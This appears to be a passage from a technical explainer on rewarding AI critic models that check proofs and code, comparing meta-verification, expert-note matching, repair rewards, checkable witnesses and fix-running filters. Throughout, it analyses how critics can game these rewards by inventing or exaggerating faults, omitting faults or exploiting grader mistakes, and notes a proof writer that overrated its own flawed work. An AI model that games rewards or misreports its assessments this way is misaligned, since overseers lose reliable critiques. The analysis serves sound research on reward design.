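The critic now gets a higher reward for reporting the real gap than the invented one, even when it exaggerates the real gap. Exaggerating still lowers its reward twice, once because the score is wrong and once because the issue doesn't justify that score. This is useful because critics of proofs can be much too severe. In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error.

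With meta-verification in the reward, the average grade of the verifier's critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores remained as accurate as before. But the trained meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the increase could come from critiques that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. New grades from mathematicians would be better evidence.

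Mathematicians graded the proofs that the finished system wrote, checked and revised, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The score is good evidence that the checking helps to produce correct proofs, but it doesn't measure how many of the criticisms made along the way identified real faults.

Meta-verification, as DeepSeek describes it, also does little to stop the critic from leaving out faults. If a proof worth 0.5 has two minor gaps, a critic that names only one of them can still justify the right score and earn full reward.

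DeepSeek used the same reward to train its proof writer to criticise its own work. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the writer tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24, and graded the self-assessment by $R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$. For a worthless proof, the writer gets a reward of 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it correctly describes the fatal flaw and predicts a score of 0.

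### Matching an expert's list of faults

Kong and colleagues also trained a critic of their own, using about 2,000 expert annotations of model-written proofs. For each proof, the experts marked the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix, and explained what was wrong. During training, a language model compared the critic's output with the experts' notes, under instructions not to grade the proof again itself. It gave one of four grades:

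| Grade | Reward | What the critic did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 1 | Accepted a correct proof, or found every relevant error in a flawed one without any material false claim |
| Basic match | 0.75 | Found the fatal error, but missed smaller ones or added a few minor false claims |
| Poor match | 0.5 | Rightly rejected the proof, but missed the fatal error or made serious or numerous false claims |
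| Wrong polarity | 0 | Reached the wrong verdict |

A claim counts as a false positive if it concerns a step the experts didn't mark, if its reason doesn't match theirs, or if the text of the proof doesn't support it. However, the experts didn't need to annotate steps after the fatal error, so a claim about one of those steps doesn't count as false just because the step is unmarked.

A critic therefore can't earn full reward with a material false claim. But it can earn half by rejecting a flawed proof for made-up reasons, which leaves some incentive to guess. Suppose every proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and a critic assigns probability $q$ to a proof being flawed but can't find a flaw. Accepting the proof earns $1-q$ on average. Rejecting it for an invented reason earns $q$ on average if only the verdict counts, which is better than accepting when $q$ exceeds 1/2. Under Kong and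 colleagues' reward, the same rejection earns $q/2$, which is better only when $q$ exceeds 2/3.

Under DeepSeek's reward, the answer depends on the meta-verifier. If it gives an invented fault a grade of 0 with probability $d$ and a grade of 1 otherwise, inventing earns $(1-d)q$ and pays when

$$q>\frac{1}{2-d}$$

A meta-verifier that catches half of the invented faults gives the same threshold as Kong and colleagues' half reward. One that catches 90% raises the threshold to 91%, and one that catches them all removes the incentive to invent faults. The critic will then accept many proofs that it correctly suspects are flawed, so a stricter check on claims raises precision but somewhat lowers recall.

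Because the reward treats the experts' notes as complete, it also penalises the critic for reporting a genuine error that the experts overlooked. The critic can overstate faults too, since it doesn't have to say which errors are fatal and no criterion penalises it for making a small one sound serious.

Kong and colleagues tested their critic on 94 held-out proofs, adding one change at a time. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

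| Training | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for matching the experts' notes | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| The same, with more annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, although a five-point gap on so few proofs is only a handful of cases. The last two rows show a larger effect. Most of the additional annotated proofs were flawed, and training on them made the critic reject more valid proofs. The team then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models judged correct. The share of valid proofs accepted rose by almost 25 points, while the share of flawed proofs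 rejected fell by less than three. This supports the suspicion that training mostly on flawed answers teaches a critic to raise false alarms.

The final version runs the critic eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. This raised the share of flawed proofs rejected to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If false alarms had been independent across runs, only about 19% of valid proofs would have been accepted by all eight ($0.814^8$). The critic must have been rejecting largely the same valid proofs every time, so voting over more critiques would remove few of its false alarms.

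### Rewarding a successful repair

A critic can also be rewarded for the revised answer its critique leads to. An actor model answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor answers again. The critic is rewarded if the new answer is right. Yu and colleagues used a version in which a judge model compared the revision with the original. In *Critique-RL* (October 2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues studied a version with an answer key, mainly on mathematics problems. This version needs neither raters nor a list of faults.

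A repair can succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique. Suppose a critic falsely claims that the moving-average function computes its first average wrongly, when the planted bug affects only the later ones. If the actor rewrites the whole function, gets the index right and passes the tests, the critic earns full reward. Meanwhile, a critic that correctly identifies the faulty index earns nothing if the actor fails to fix it.

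Xi and colleagues found that repair rewards made critics better at judging either right or wrong answers, but worse at judging the other. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer produced an overly conservative critic, which protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Rewarding the improvement over the first answer had the same result, as expected, because the critic can't change the first answer, so subtracting that answer's score doesn't affect which critique is best. They also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more wrong answers but led the actor to spoil more right ones.

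A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a critic can't tell whether an answer is right, and that urging a change would fix a wrong answer as often as it would spoil a right one. Under the ordinary reward, which depends only on the final answer, urging a change raises the expected reward when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 1/2. With rewards of 1 and 0.2, the threshold is 1/6. The actor got about a third of these problems wrong, so this critic would do best by approving every answer under the ordinary reward and objecting to every answer under the other.

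Critique-RL deals with this in two stages:

1. The critic earns 1 if its verdict on the actor's first answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
2. The critic earns a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that stage 1 produced.

The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter actor and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only repair.

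| Critic | Correct answers after revision (%) | Correct verdicts on first answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.9 | – |
| Imitation of filtered critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 |
| Critique-RL without stage 1 | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Critique-RL with only repair rewarded in stage 2 | 47.3 | 77.7 |

The verdicts improved far more than the repairs did. In a test with a stronger actor on unfamiliar problems from TheoremQA, the actor's first answers were right 21.6% of the time. CTRL's verdicts were right 21.3% of the time, about what a critic would score by approving every answer, yet the actor's accuracy rose to 29.0% after revision. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but accuracy after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.4%. Most of the improvement in the actor's accuracy evidently didn't require accurate verdicts.

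Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade 600 Critique-RL critiques that had led the actor from a wrong answer to a right one. They report that 96.2% of these critiques made the correct judgement and 93.3% were of high quality. About 23 therefore misjudged the answer and about 40 weren't of high quality, yet all of these would have received the reward for repair. The sample doesn't cover critiques of correct answers, where a critic could invent a fault, or critiques that failed to help.

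Adding a reward for a correct verdict doesn't solve this problem. A critic still earns the full reward if it rightly calls an answer wrong but blames a correct step, and the revision happens to fix the answer.

### Evidence that a checker can test

Another approach makes the critic prove each claim. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, from February 2026, a critique must come with a witness, meaning evidence such as a counterexample that someone can check by looking at only a small part of the answer. Given a question $q$, an answer $a$, a witness $w$ and a budget $B$ of time or effort, the checker returns one of three results:

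$$\text{Check}(w;\,q,a,B)\in\{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

The witness for the wrong index in the moving-average function could be the list from the contractor's description of the bug, since anyone can run the function on that list and see the wrong result. To support the false claim that the function crashes when `k` equals the length of the list, the critic would have to supply a list that makes it crash, and no such list exists.

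The paper uses witnesses to compare models, not to train critics. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. Models that weren't involved in a dispute judged it. People with master's degrees or doctorates then spent about 90 hours in all deciding the cases where those judges disagreed. When weaker models replaced the people, the final ranking hardly changed. This suggests that checking a specific claim takes much less skill than solving the problem, although a ranking can stay the same even if some individual decisions change.

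The protocol's scoring would need changes before it could serve as a reward. A critique wins if it identifies at least one material error that the checker upholds, so a critic could add false claims to a true one and still win. Judges can reject critiques that make too many claims, but a critique with one true claim and two false ones might well pass. Scoring each claim separately would fix this.

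The protocol drops unresolved claims. Without a penalty for them, a critic could learn to make its doubtful claims too vague to reject. A penalty would discourage that, but it would also penalize the critic for reporting real faults that are slow to confirm.

The filter that Jin and Chen used to overturn false rejections treats the model's proposed fix as the evidence. Besides the benchmark's tests, it runs both programs on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description, then decides as follows:

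| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturn the rejection |
| Passes | Fails | Overturn the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the rejection |

Besides improving results on MBPP, the filter cut the average share of correct programs that models rejected on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. On QuixBugs, a small collection of faulty algorithms, that share fell from 51.0% to 24.0%. However, models accepted slightly more buggy programs with the filter. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 1.8% of them on HumanEval, up from none.

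The filter can dismiss a correct warning if the tests are weak. CriticGPT's proposed fix for the file function behaves exactly like the original on ordinary paths inside and outside `/safedir`. The filter would therefore overturn the rejection unless the tests included a path such as `/safedir_private`.

The filter checks the verdict and the fix, but not the explanation. If the original program fails and the fix passes, the filter accepts the rejection even if the model described the wrong bug. A critic trained with this filter as its reward would lose credit for most invented faults in correct programs, but could still give false reasons for rejecting broken ones, as with a repair reward.

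### Training the reader

All these methods change the critic. False claims would also do less harm if whoever reads the critique were better at rejecting them. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is one such reader, but it was trained on claims from an ordinary verifier, and a critic under pressure to earn reward may make false claims that are more convincing.

A reader could instead train against a critic that is rewarded for misleading it. The critic would invent an error in a correct solution and earn a point if the reader rejected the solution. Unlike in Self-Play Critic, the deception would be in the critique rather than the solution. The reader would also need honest critiques of flawed solutions, or it could win every game by ignoring critics.

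Such a game needs solutions that are known to be correct, so it suits mathematics and well-tested code. The reader could later be used to reward a critic on harder problems, if the reader's scepticism carried over to them. Human raters might benefit from similar practice, since raters who have seen only sincere critiques have had little reason to learn to recognise invented faults that sound plausible.

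### Where people still have to rate

The table lists what each reward requires and which bad critiques it can let through.

| Reward | What it needs | What it can fail to penalise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rating on planted errors | A description of the planted error and a rater | False claims that the rater can't refute |
| Correct verdict | A known verdict on each answer | Any invented fault in an answer that really is flawed |
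| Correct verdict and meta-verification | Expert scores for answers and for critiques | Inventions that fool the meta-verifier, and some omitted faults |
| Match with expert notes | A list of the faults in each answer | Part of the cost of false claims, and overstated severity |
| Successful repair | An answer key or tests, and a model to revise the answer | False claims that don't prevent a repair |
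| Upheld witness | A reliable checker and claims that are quick to check | False claims made alongside a real one |
| Running the proposed fix | Tests that expose the fault | A false explanation attached to a working fix |

All of these rewards except the first require a way to check whether an answer or a claim is right. People often have to provide that check. Mathematicians scored DeepSeek's proofs and critiques, and experts wrote the notes that Kong and colleagues' critic had to match.

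DeepSeek later reduced its reliance on human annotation. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several critiques, and several rounds of meta-verification decided by majority whether each critique's issues were real. The proof received the lowest score that any critique had given it, if enough critiques with that score were confirmed. If no critique found a confirmed issue, the proof received a perfect score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and DeepSeek says its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every critique misses an error, the proof still gets a perfect score, and the verifier learns to accept that error.

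Many tasks have no fact of this kind to start from. Xi and colleagues also tried their method on summaries of news articles, where no answer key exists, and used a reward model's score instead. The critic's average error in predicting that score fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. But such a reward model learns from preferences between answers, so the critic was still learning from judgements of quality, with the reward model's mistakes added.

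Code has the same problem when a complaint concerns the user's needs. No test can show whether a user would mind that a function opens files only for reading, so someone who understands what the user wanted still has to rate such comments.
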